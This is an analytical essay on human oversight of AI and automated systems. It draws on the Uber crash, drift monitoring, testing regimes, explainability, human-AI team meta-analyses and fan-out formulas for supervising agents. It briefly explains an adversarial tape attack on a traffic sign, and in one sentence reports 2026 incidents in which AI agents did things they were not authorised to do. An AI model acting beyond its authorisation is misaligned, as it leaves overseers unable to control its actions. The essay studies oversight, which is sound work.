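The idea of auditability predates 2023, when Cummings presented it as an addition to the engineers' list. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) used an existing definition of it as the ability of interested outsiders to examine, understand and review an algorithm's behaviour. *Quality Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) lists auditability among the characteristics it collects from earlier publications.

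Cummings puts more weight on repeating the audit to reveal drift. Datasheets and model cards provide some of what an auditor needs, but in 2023 she knew of no organised auditing across companies or agencies. The 2020 paper also recommends that auditors test typical and unusual scenarios. In the Uber case, checking the data might have revealed too few examples of people crossing in the middle of a block, and testing that scenario would have shown how the software responded.

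A passive attack leaves the computer alone and changes something that the computer will observe. In Cummings's example, a small piece of tape on a speed limit sign made a Tesla accelerate towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone. A simple model shows how small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it adds up its inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$, to give a score. Someone who can change every input by at most ε can shift the score by up to

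$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

To do this, the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. If an image has 10,000 pixels, each pixel can change by 0.01, and the weights average 0.02 in size, the score can shift by 2. Changes too small for a person to notice could reverse a decision made by a margin of 1. Tape changes a few pixels by a large amount, and a real network is more complicated than a single sum, but in both cases a change that means little to a person can greatly change the model's output.

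Cummings asks engineers to identify and mitigate such weaknesses but does not say how much resistance is enough. A car maker would still need to decide which alterations to test, such as tape, mud and stickers, and how many wrong readings it can accept.

### Who looks after the model?

Cummings proposes a new workforce to maintain data and models. Its members would curate databases, check the quality of data and models, and judge whether the data still fit the conditions of use. They would also work with testers to trace the effects of any problem. One of the five lessons in her slides, *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, is that "Maintaining AI is just as important as creating AI."

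One of their main jobs would be monitoring for drift. They could compare current inputs with the training data, which requires no labels. At the airport with the runway cameras, this would detect the first snow but not the new rule that counts rubber fragments as debris, because the rule doesn't change how the photographs look. To catch that, someone would have to label recent photographs by the new rule and compare the labels with the model's answers.

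Checking answers takes many cases. Suppose that a model's error rate was $p_0$ at release and has risen to $p_1$. The number of randomly chosen cases that staff must check to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

If errors rise from 2 to 3 per cent, *n* is about 1,400 cases. Staff who check 50 cases a week would need 28 weeks, during which the model would make 50 per cent more errors than before. They could respond sooner by checking more cases or by concentrating on those where errors do most harm.

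Cummings does not compare having a separate workforce maintain models with having developers maintain their own. Developers know the system better, but they may be slow to look for faults in their own work, especially when a release date is near. Uber made its safety and training teams independent of its developers after the crash for a similar reason.

### Open questions about testing

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) check that a system meets its requirements and works in use. Engineers usually test a system during development and then again under operating conditions. Cummings argues that this sequence does not suit software that changes constantly and does not specifically target a learned model's blind spots. In 2023 she saw no consensus in industry or government on what TEVV would be adequate.

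**Simulation or the real world?** Companies prefer to do most testing in simulation because it is cheaper and easier to schedule. But a simulation includes only what its makers thought to put in. In Volvo's simulation, the sensors worked perfectly and the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. A similar simulation of Uber's system, with perfect recognition built in, would not have shown the changing classifications.

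Testing on a closed track is a compromise that uses real sensors without endangering pedestrians, though someone must still choose the scenario. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably, which supports Volvo's simulation.

Public roads present situations that nobody thought of, but they do so slowly. If *n* independent trips pass without a serious failure, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

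$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if every trip had been automated and uneventful, Uber could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 trips. The calculation also assumes the software stayed the same, and each update makes the earlier trips weaker evidence about the current version.

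Cummings asks how developers can find cases at the edge of a system's abilities, particularly where people operate the system or could be harmed. Some of these cases are rare only in the data. Uber's drivers, for example, routinely met jaywalkers, so asking them would have led developers to test for jaywalkers. The incident record that Cummings proposes would collect such knowledge from users.

**When should developers test again?** She wants routine tests after release, including tests with people, whenever the software or its surroundings change meaningfully. She admits that someone still has to define "meaningful". The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much it matters, and so is the average score. Suppose an old version makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and a new one makes 150. If the new version fixes 110 of the old errors but introduces 60, its users face 60 failures on cases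 where they had learned to trust the system. A developer could set a limit on new failures, with a stricter limit for dangerous ones.

A change in staffing can matter as much as a change in code. When Uber removed the second employee, it changed how people supervised the automated driving system, even if the system itself stayed the same. A rule that requires new tests only after software updates would not have covered this change.

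Cummings also asks how to test for problems that emerge when many systems act together. In one example from her slides, self-driving taxis run by Cruise blocked traffic in San Francisco for hours. Testing one taxi on an empty street would not predict that. Her other questions are how to certify a system that does not behave the same way every time, and how much risk is acceptable. She expects the answer to differ between a self-driving tank and a private car.

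### Freeze the model or let it keep learning?

Retesting is hardest if a model changes while it is in use. Grote (2023), in *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, says developers can either freeze the model and update it only at intervals, or let it learn continuously from new data. Freezing it lets them tell users and regulators what data it learned from and how it uses that data. Grote sees a moral dilemma because continuous learning might lead to better decisions, which can save lives in acute medical care.

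This choice arises for fewer systems than Grote's article suggests. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between releases, although the article gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that changes by itself as new data arrive. A chatbot can store notes about a user or look up new information without changing its weights. Both can change its answers, so freezing the weights does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same.

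Developers can also choose how often to update a frozen model. Suppose that it handles *N* cases a month, that drift raises its error rate by *d* each month, that each error costs *h*, and that testing an update costs *K*. If every update removes the accumulated drift, updating every *T* months has an average monthly cost of

$$C(T)=\frac{NhdT}{2}+\frac{K}{T},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\quad T=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{Nhd}}$$

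If a system handles 10,000 cases a month, its error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, each error costs £100 and each round of testing costs £18,000, the best interval between tests is six months. If each error costs £10,000, the best interval falls to about 18 days.

This supports Grote's point that waiting is harmful when errors are serious. But a faulty update would also do more harm in such a setting, so each update needs more thorough testing, which lengthens the wait again. A continuously learning model avoids the delay because it isn't fully tested before each change. In acute care it may also learn from misleading results. If doctors treat the patients it flags as high-risk and those patients recover, it could learn to rate similar patients as low-risk.

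The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan. Congress put this into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

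For example, the manufacturer of a model that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The manufacturer could commit to releasing the new version only if it still detects at least 90 per cent of tumours, with no more false alarms than the old version, on images that were not used in training. Such a plan is more flexible than never allowing the model to change, and regulators know the limits of each change before it happens. But a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw.

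### What engineers had adopted or tested by 2026

Systems engineers have moved in the direction Cummings recommended. In a history of AI testing in *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Tyler Cody and Peter Beling write that in 2020 engineers were still learning to treat a model as a working part of a system. By 2022, a series of research workshops was calling for tests of AI within the whole system, and by 2024 the organisers described testing as a continuous activity. This history shows what researchers recommended, but not how many companies followed the advice.

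Cody and Beling raise a problem that Cummings doesn't list. Engineers now use AI to help write requirements, code and tests, so Cody and Beling want them to evaluate the process that produces these as well as the finished system. Suppose an AI agent misreads "stop for people crossing the road" as "stop for people at crosswalks". It could then write software and tests that cover only crosswalks. The software would pass every test but still endanger people who cross elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

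Another article in the same issue addresses Cummings's question of whether people and AI should work separately or as a team. Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, with a person, an AI or both judging whether each road was clear. They combined seven ways of sharing this judgement with three ways of choosing a detour to make 21 arrangements, and ran 5,000 simulations in each environment.

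Singh and Szajnfarber conclude that developers should test different ways of combining people and AI, as well as the model itself. In their study, a vehicle hit more mines as the map grew if a person judged every road or approved the AI's judgements, but results stayed steady when the AI worked alone. When the terrain changed, the person working alone coped well, as did an arrangement where the person judged first and passed doubtful cases to the AI. The reverse arrangement, where the AI passed doubtful cases to a person, was among the most sensitive to terrain.

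No people took part in the simulation, and its results depend on numbers the researchers chose. On grassy ground, the simulated person started with an accuracy of 75 to 85 per cent and the AI with 65 to 75. The researchers lowered the person's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point on average with every decision, so after 40 decisions the person would be no better than the AI. Real operators might tire faster, more slowly or not at all, so the study provides a method for comparing arrangements but no evidence about which one to use.

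Some projects also require auditability in writing. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a drone meant to help medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. The project's checklist requires an auditing system that covers the AI from design to deployment, with traceable data sources. The paper adds that the project could have made its principles verifiable by first defining the users, the setting, the time pressure and the consequences of failure. The engineers could then have measured how effectively and efficiently medics achieved their goals with the drone.

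### The cost of long checklists

Developers have good reason to object to lists as long as Cummings's. Her fourteen considerations and eleven quality requirements make 25 entries before any testing starts. If each took two people a week, the list would take 50 person-weeks, and some entries would need repeating after every important update. Cummings does not rank the entries or estimate how much work they require. Her article, a perspective piece, does not compare projects that followed her advice with projects that did not. A team that works through all 25 could spend time on minor points and have less left for the most dangerous ones.

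Uber's record supports part of this objection. The company already banned drivers from using phones and required them to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. In the eleven months before March 2018, Uber reviewed camera recordings that showed 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. But it checked recordings only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Another written rule about phones would have made little difference unless Uber also paid someone to watch the recordings.

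## What should the person overseeing the system be given?

Uber's safety driver could brake or steer at any time, but the car had no display showing her that its software kept reclassifying the woman ahead. A display would have helped her little, though, because she was looking at her phone. An overseer needs information about the system and must stay involved enough to use it. Most remedies researchers propose for systems in use help mainly with one of these needs.

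### Transparency and explainability

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* distinguishes transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. Transparency means showing in real time what the system is doing, how well it is coping and what it will do next, which supports the overseer's situation awareness. Explainability means giving the reasons for the system's outputs, which helps the overseer build a mental model of what it takes into account and where its limits lie. A driver with three seconds to brake has no time for explanations and can use only the real-time display.

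Other researchers use "transparency" more broadly. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) list several meanings, including keeping records that investigators can trace and exposing unfair bias.

Developers can explain a system's output by building a simpler model that imitates the system, changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes, or drawing a heatmap over a picture to mark the regions that counted most. Endsley considers these methods more useful to developers than to end users, who must still work out from many separate explanations how the system will behave in the next case. Users may also misread the explanations. A heatmap over an X-ray shows which pixels influenced the model, but a doctor could take it to show what is causing the patient's symptoms.

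*Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), recommends treating explanation as a dialogue. In its invented example, a program correctly labels a picture of a fish, but the user suspects it recognised only the sea anemones in the background. The user asks what it would answer without the anemones, and it still answers "fish", which resolves a doubt that a single heatmap would have left open.

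Endsley divides the information an overseer needs for transparency into three parts. The first is the task itself, such as the state of a patient. The second is what information the AI has, how it interprets that information, how confident it is and whether it can handle what is coming. The third is the division of work, including which jobs the AI currently has and what it is about to do.

Endsley cites two reviews from 2022 that found benefits from transparency, including better situation awareness, more trust and fewer out-of-the-loop problems. More trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy. The result also doesn't hold for every display, since the interface described earlier for checking software agents made people faster and more confident but no more accurate.

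Endsley acknowledges that even a good display fails if the overseer's attention is elsewhere. Researchers have made less progress on that problem. Yueying Chu and Peng Liu reviewed research on automated driving in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a 2023 special issue of *Ergonomics*, and found no effective intervention aimed directly at preventing complacency.

### An insulin pump with two displays

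The CIEHF white paper warns that an infusion pump that adjusts a patient's medication by itself cannot allow for treatment that nobody has recorded. Suppose such a pump controls the blood glucose of an intensive care patient who is fed through a tube. If staff pause the feed for a scan and forget to record the pause, the pump will calculate doses as if the feed were still running.

In this simplified example, glucose starts at 8.0 mmol/L and falls by 0.05 a minute. It keeps falling even after the pump cuts the insulin, because insulin already in the body is still working. The nurse needs to act before glucose reaches 4.0.

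| Time | What happens | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Glucose is 8.0 and insulin runs at 4 units an hour | "Auto", glucose 8.0 | Also shows that the feed is recorded as running, last confirmed at 08:00 |
| 10:30 | Glucose is 6.5 and the pump halves the insulin | "Auto", glucose 6.5 | Also shows the cut in insulin, an unexpectedly fast fall and a request to check the feed |
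| 10:50 | Glucose is 5.5 and the pump stops the insulin | "Auto", glucose 5.5 | Sounds an alert that insulin has stopped and glucose will reach 4.0 at about 11:20 |
| 11:20 | Glucose reaches 4.0 if nobody has acted | Sounds a low-glucose alarm | Sounds the same alarm, 30 minutes after the alert |

The forecast at 10:50 comes from dividing the remaining margin by the rate of fall:

$$t=\frac{5.5-4.0}{0.05}=30\ \text{minutes}$$

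Every number on the poor display is correct. But the pump can only lower glucose, so it can do nothing more once it has stopped the insulin, and the display does not show this for half an hour. Bainbridge had warned about controllers that hide a growing fault by compensating for it.

The better display is transparent but explains very little. It doesn't show how the pump calculates a dose, which a nurse doesn't need to know at 10:50. An explanation would be useful the next day, when the team asks why the pump gave so much insulin after 10:00. They would learn from it that the calculation depends on the feeding record.

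More information also takes more of the overseer's attention. If a nurse looks after six pumps and each signals for a check twice an hour, the nurse gets a signal every five minutes on average. The CIEHF white paper cites an independent test of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was much less accurate than in its original validation and produced many false alerts. A designer might therefore show the 10:30 message silently and sound an alert only at 10:50.

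Hospitals could compare the two displays before buying a pump. The white paper describes one method in which researchers run a realistic simulation, freeze it without warning and question the participants. At 10:40 they might ask nurses how much insulin the patient is receiving, why glucose is falling and what it will be in half an hour. Each question tests one of the three parts of situation awareness, so wrong answers would show which part the display fails to support.

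### What two professional bodies recommend

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society makes eleven recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. Four apply to AI in general: labeling its outputs and their sources, marking false content as fake, exposing and eliminating bias, and holding developers liable for how their systems perform.

The other seven are for safety-critical uses. HFES wants these systems to explain their outputs, show their current state and confidence, alert people when they need to step in, and revert to a safe state after a failure. It also wants developers to test the systems with representative users, train operators, and retrain them after every software update. A system that runs without a human operator would need certification that it is at least as safe as an experienced, unimpaired person.

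HFES says developers must show through user tests that people can detect a failing system and take over in the time available, even when their vigilance is low and they have competing tasks. A trial with alert volunteers who expect a failure would not be enough.

The eight principles in the CIEHF white paper are situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, human–AI teaming, training, relationships between staff and patients, and ethical issues. Much of what an overseer needs appears in both lists.

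| Subject | HFES | CIEHF |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Show the AI's assessment of the situation, its mode and its confidence | Design AI to support people's situation awareness |
| Explanation | Give reasons for each output in a form that suits the user | Let users question the AI's behaviour |
| Over-reliance | Test whether users notice failures, even when distracted | Guard against uncritical reliance, for example through explanation and training |
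| Training | Teach the system's limits, and repeat the training after updates | Teach how the AI works and let staff practise their own skills |
| Bias | Expose and eliminate it, and tell users about known limits | Treat fairness and bias as ethical issues |

The HFES and CIEHF documents differ mainly in purpose. HFES writes requirements that a regulator could adapt, while CIEHF wants to start a conversation among developers, buyers and clinicians. Unlike HFES, CIEHF also makes workload a separate principle. A Google Health system for detecting diabetic eye disease illustrates one reason to do so. It performed well on existing images but caused extra work in Thai clinics, because it rejected many photographs that human readers could assess. Staff retook them and patients waited longer. Explaining each rejection more clearly would not have removed that work.

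This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the HFES statement shares several passages almost word for word with Endsley's article and both draw on the same research into older automation. Neither compares organisations that follow its advice with those that do not.

### Do people and AI perform better together?

All this advice assumes that a well-equipped person improves the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, checked this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers converted the results to Hedges' *g*:

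$$g=J\,\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2$ is the difference between two average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores and *J* is a small correction for sample size. If people score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means the average rises to about 66.

| Combination compared with | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
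|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

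On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination showed a loss in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. It showed a gain in creation tasks, such as writing or making images, but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, so the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

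One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When they classified birds, the AI's accuracy was the same, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

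A little algebra shows why overruling a strong AI is risky. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The accuracy of the combination is

$$a(1-s)+(1-a)c,\qquad\text{which exceeds } a \text{ only if}\quad c>\frac{a}{1-a}\,s$$

If an AI is right 73 per cent of the time, an overseer improves accuracy only if *c*, the share of wrong answers they correct, is more than 2.7 times *s*, the share of right answers they spoil. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *s*. An overseer who spoils only one in 200 of that AI's right answers must therefore correct about half of its wrong ones to avoid lowering accuracy.

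An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still prevent the few errors that would kill someone, and in some uses the law requires human oversight. The experiments also mostly involved separate decisions in which a person made the final choice, so they provide little evidence about someone who monitors a plant or a car for hours.

The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People and AI working together again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments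 never tested the AI alone.

The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. But people found the same pattern in a different set of studies, so extraction errors are less likely to have produced it. On average, more capable AI has not removed the loss.

### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. A 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues suggests why explanations can fail to improve performance. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

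The 2026 results look more favourable, with explanations from the AI associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without.

The two findings may be compatible. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and an AI 90 per cent. If persuasive explanations lead the person to accept every answer, their score rises to 90 per cent, but they have caught none of the AI's errors. That might satisfy an organisation that wants better average results, but it should not satisfy one that employs the person as a safeguard, which needs to measure how many wrong answers people reject.

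Confidence displays address a different problem, the overseer's limited time. They work only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. If a calibrated system handles 800 cases with 98 per cent confidence and 200 with 70 per cent, it will make about 16 errors in the high-confidence cases and 60 in the low-confidence ones. A reviewer who has time to check 200 cases and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them will find about 12 errors by choosing cases at random, but 48 by choosing the low-confidence ones. If the system wrongly reports 98 per cent for every case, the reviewer loses this advantage.

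The gain from seeing an AI's confidence depends on the reviewer knowing something the AI does not. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, participants predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them judge when to rely on it, but their final predictions were no more accurate. People who struggle with the same cases as the AI can't do much with a warning that a case is hard.

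Other designs make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, with the aim of keeping their judgement independent of the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs in 2021 with 199 participants, who chose replacements for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. In one design participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, in another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. Together these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

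This is a problem for any organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also takes time, and would be impossible where the AI must act within seconds. Even for slower work, the best order remains uncertain. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, says users are unlikely to recognise how the timing of AI advice affects their judgement, and calls for more research on it. It also suggests considering whether the AI should monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. The person then does the work and stays in practice, though a bad check could still lead someone to abandon a correct answer.

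### Letting the overseer correct the system

Overseers often want to correct a system as well as overrule it, and their corrections can help developers deal with drift. But making corrections may change how people see the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this effect.

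In the first, 107 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 pictures in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the boxes in each picture were right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some participants that the system would learn from their answers, but it never changed and was right for 80 per cent of the pictures in every round.

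Participants nevertheless rated the system as less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who had corrected the boxes viewed how it had changed more negatively than those who had not. Telling participants that the system was learning made no significant difference.

The abstract also reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. An earlier study by the same researchers found this, but in the new experiment neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in perceived accuracy came close. The new experiment also reused some of the earlier study's data, so it is not an independent replication.

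In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some also changed the list of words the program had marked as most relevant. The program was again right 80 per cent of the time throughout, but this time participants thought it was improving. The type of feedback they gave had no significant effect.

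Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box drawn around a face draws attention to an obvious mistake, whereas choosing relevant words is a matter of opinion and feels more like teaching the program to think as you do. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the face task used 30 pictures per round, while the word task used 15 pieces of text.

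In the experiments, people's impressions drifted in opposite directions while accuracy stayed the same, so an overseer's sense that a system is getting better or worse is weak evidence about the system. A display could show the system's measured accuracy on recently checked cases and any changes developers have made in response to corrections. The experiments did not test such a display, or whether giving feedback made people better at catching errors.

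### Hold automation back, or shift control?

Designers who give the overseer better information still have to decide how much of the work that person should do. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that either a person or a machine should control a task, and that "anything in between only causes problems for system performance." Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers wait to automate a task until the machine can take it over completely. Until then, they use technology to help with specific problems while the person stays in control. A carmaker that followed this principle might sell blind-spot warnings and, eventually, a car that needs no driver, but not a car that drives itself while a person supervises it.

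The argument is strongest for continuous control, because a driver who steers all the time already knows where the other cars are and never has to take over. Human factors research has found that too little work can be as harmful as too much. Following the cliff-edge principle avoids giving people a job with almost nothing to do, and so avoids the automation conundrum.

The main difficulty with this principle is finding out when the machine is ready. Simulations and closed-track tests aren't enough to establish this, and testing on public roads usually means asking someone to watch a machine that is not yet ready, as Uber's safety driver was doing. The principle could spare customers this job but still leave it to test drivers.

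Waiting for full automation can also lead to deaths. Suppose a fleet has 100 serious crashes a year with people driving, and full automation is five years away. Holding back partial automation for those five years would mean 100 extra crashes if it would have cut the yearly number to 80, but would prevent 100 if it would have raised the number to 120. Nobody can tell which case applies without measuring people and machine together.

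Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone in both meta-analyses, so the claim that any mixture only causes problems is too broad for work that consists of separate decisions. But part of the principle may still apply at a smaller scale, to the parts of a task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts. An organisation could follow the principle for each part by giving the AI complete control of one and a person complete control of another.

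Under variable autonomy, control shifts between person and machine as conditions change. According to Methnani and colleagues, designers must decide which parts of the system's autonomy can change, who can change them and when. In some systems only the person can start a transfer of control, while in others the machine can too. For example, a drone might fly itself over open ground and alert its operator to take over near buildings.

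This approach makes the best use of a person's limited time, because the operator can act where local knowledge or moral judgement matters without having to approve every movement. Designers also have to decide in advance who does what, which makes it harder to leave a job to someone without telling them. Methnani and her colleagues cite robotics research in which performance improved when the operator could change the robot's level of autonomy at any time.

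They also apply the idea to Apple's credit card. Applicants had complained that an algorithm supplied by Goldman Sachs gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Apple's staff couldn't explain the decisions, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. Under variable autonomy, a named person with access to the reasons could take over a disputed case. That would probably have helped, though an ordinary appeals desk with the same access and authority might have helped as much.

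The main difficulty is that the person may not be ready when control arrives. A transfer is safe only if

$$t_{\text{available}}>t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{act}}$$

In a credit dispute, the person overseeing the system has days to act. A driver may have only seconds. If the driver needs two seconds to look up, two to understand the scene and one to brake, a car that gives four seconds' warning transfers control one second too late. Frequent transfers also create a risk that each side will act as if the other is in control.

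Methnani and her colleagues say the system must allow for the possibility that a person may not respond. The HFES answer is a safe state that the machine can reach by itself. A car can sometimes pull over, but some systems have no such state. The insulin pump stopped the insulin at 10:50, which was the safest thing it could do, but the patient still needed a nurse within half an hour.

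## Can one person still oversee autonomous systems and answer for them?

The nurse who has half an hour to reach a patient may have five other pumps to watch. A good display is not enough if one person looks after too many machines. Researchers who study robot teams use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can control at once.

### How many machines per person?

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper on search-and-rescue robots, estimated this number by dividing a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Activity time (*AT*) is how long the robot makes useful progress after a command, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person has to spend on it. Some of the activity may take place while the person is still attending to the robot. If *O* is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working, and neglect time (*NT*) is how long it can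 work while the person ignores it, then

$$FO=\frac{AT}{IT}=\frac{O\times IT+NT}{IT}=O+\frac{NT}{IT}$$

A car moves while the driver steers it, so *O* is 1, but its neglect time is close to zero. Its fan-out is therefore about 1, meaning that one person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing during set-up, so *O* is 0, but it may run for months after a day of set-up, which gives it a very high fan-out.

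For machines that keep working while the operator attends to them, the formula becomes *NT*/*IT* + 1. If a drone can fly unattended for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 30/5 + 1, or 7. The operator spends five minutes on each drone in turn and returns to the first one just as it needs attention again.

That schedule has no slack. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (*WT*) to the denominator:

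$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

With five minutes of waiting, the number of drones one operator can control falls from 7 to 30/10 + 1, or 4. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or has lost situation awareness and does not know that the drone needs help.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a new plan, and the other had 13. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked out and gave an instruction, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. Including these waits in the prediction reduced fan-out for the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the operators' computer support.

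The 36 per cent cut came with the most automated support, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a display that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones.

Only three people used each kind of support, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. Queues grow as machines are added, for example, so a waiting time measured with four drones probably underestimates the wait with seven.

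Neglect time is hard to measure too. Olsen and Wood first let simulated robots run alone until they finished or got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would actually leave them. Users often expected a problem and redirected a robot early, or gave it a shorter task because they did not trust it with a longer one. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because it includes checking which robot needs help and remembering what that robot was doing.

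### What changes with AI agents?

The closest thing to a current measurement of an AI agent's neglect time is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes.

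A supervisor cannot safely ignore an agent for 16 hours on this evidence, because it would fail half the time. If failure is equally likely in every hour of work, the chance of completing a task of length *t* with a horizon of *h* is

$$P=2^{-t/h}$$

With a 16-hour horizon, a supervisor who wants a 95 per cent chance of success can assign tasks that would take a person about 71 minutes. An agent that works ten times as fast would finish each task in about seven minutes. If each result takes five minutes to check, the fan-out is 7/5 + 1, or 2.4, so the supervisor could manage two agents. Real agents do not fail at a constant rate, but the example shows that faster agents need supervision more often, so one person can manage fewer of them unless checking gets faster as well.

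Organisations have often let agents work without human intervention for shorter periods than the time horizons might suggest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Evaluation relied mainly on people in 74 per cent of the systems.

Autonomy also includes what an agent may do, such as which programs it can run and which accounts it can use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents did things they were not authorised to do.

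Another reason the fan-out formula fits AI agents badly is that agents built on the same model may all fail from the same cause. Cummings and Mitchell assumed identical vehicles that work independently, and Crandall and Cummings (2007) assumed that each robot has an independent task. If a software update stops seven agents at once and each needs five minutes of help, the last one waits half an hour and the average wait is 15 minutes. With 30 minutes of neglect time, the formula then gives 30/(5 + 15) + 1, or 2.5 agents instead of seven.

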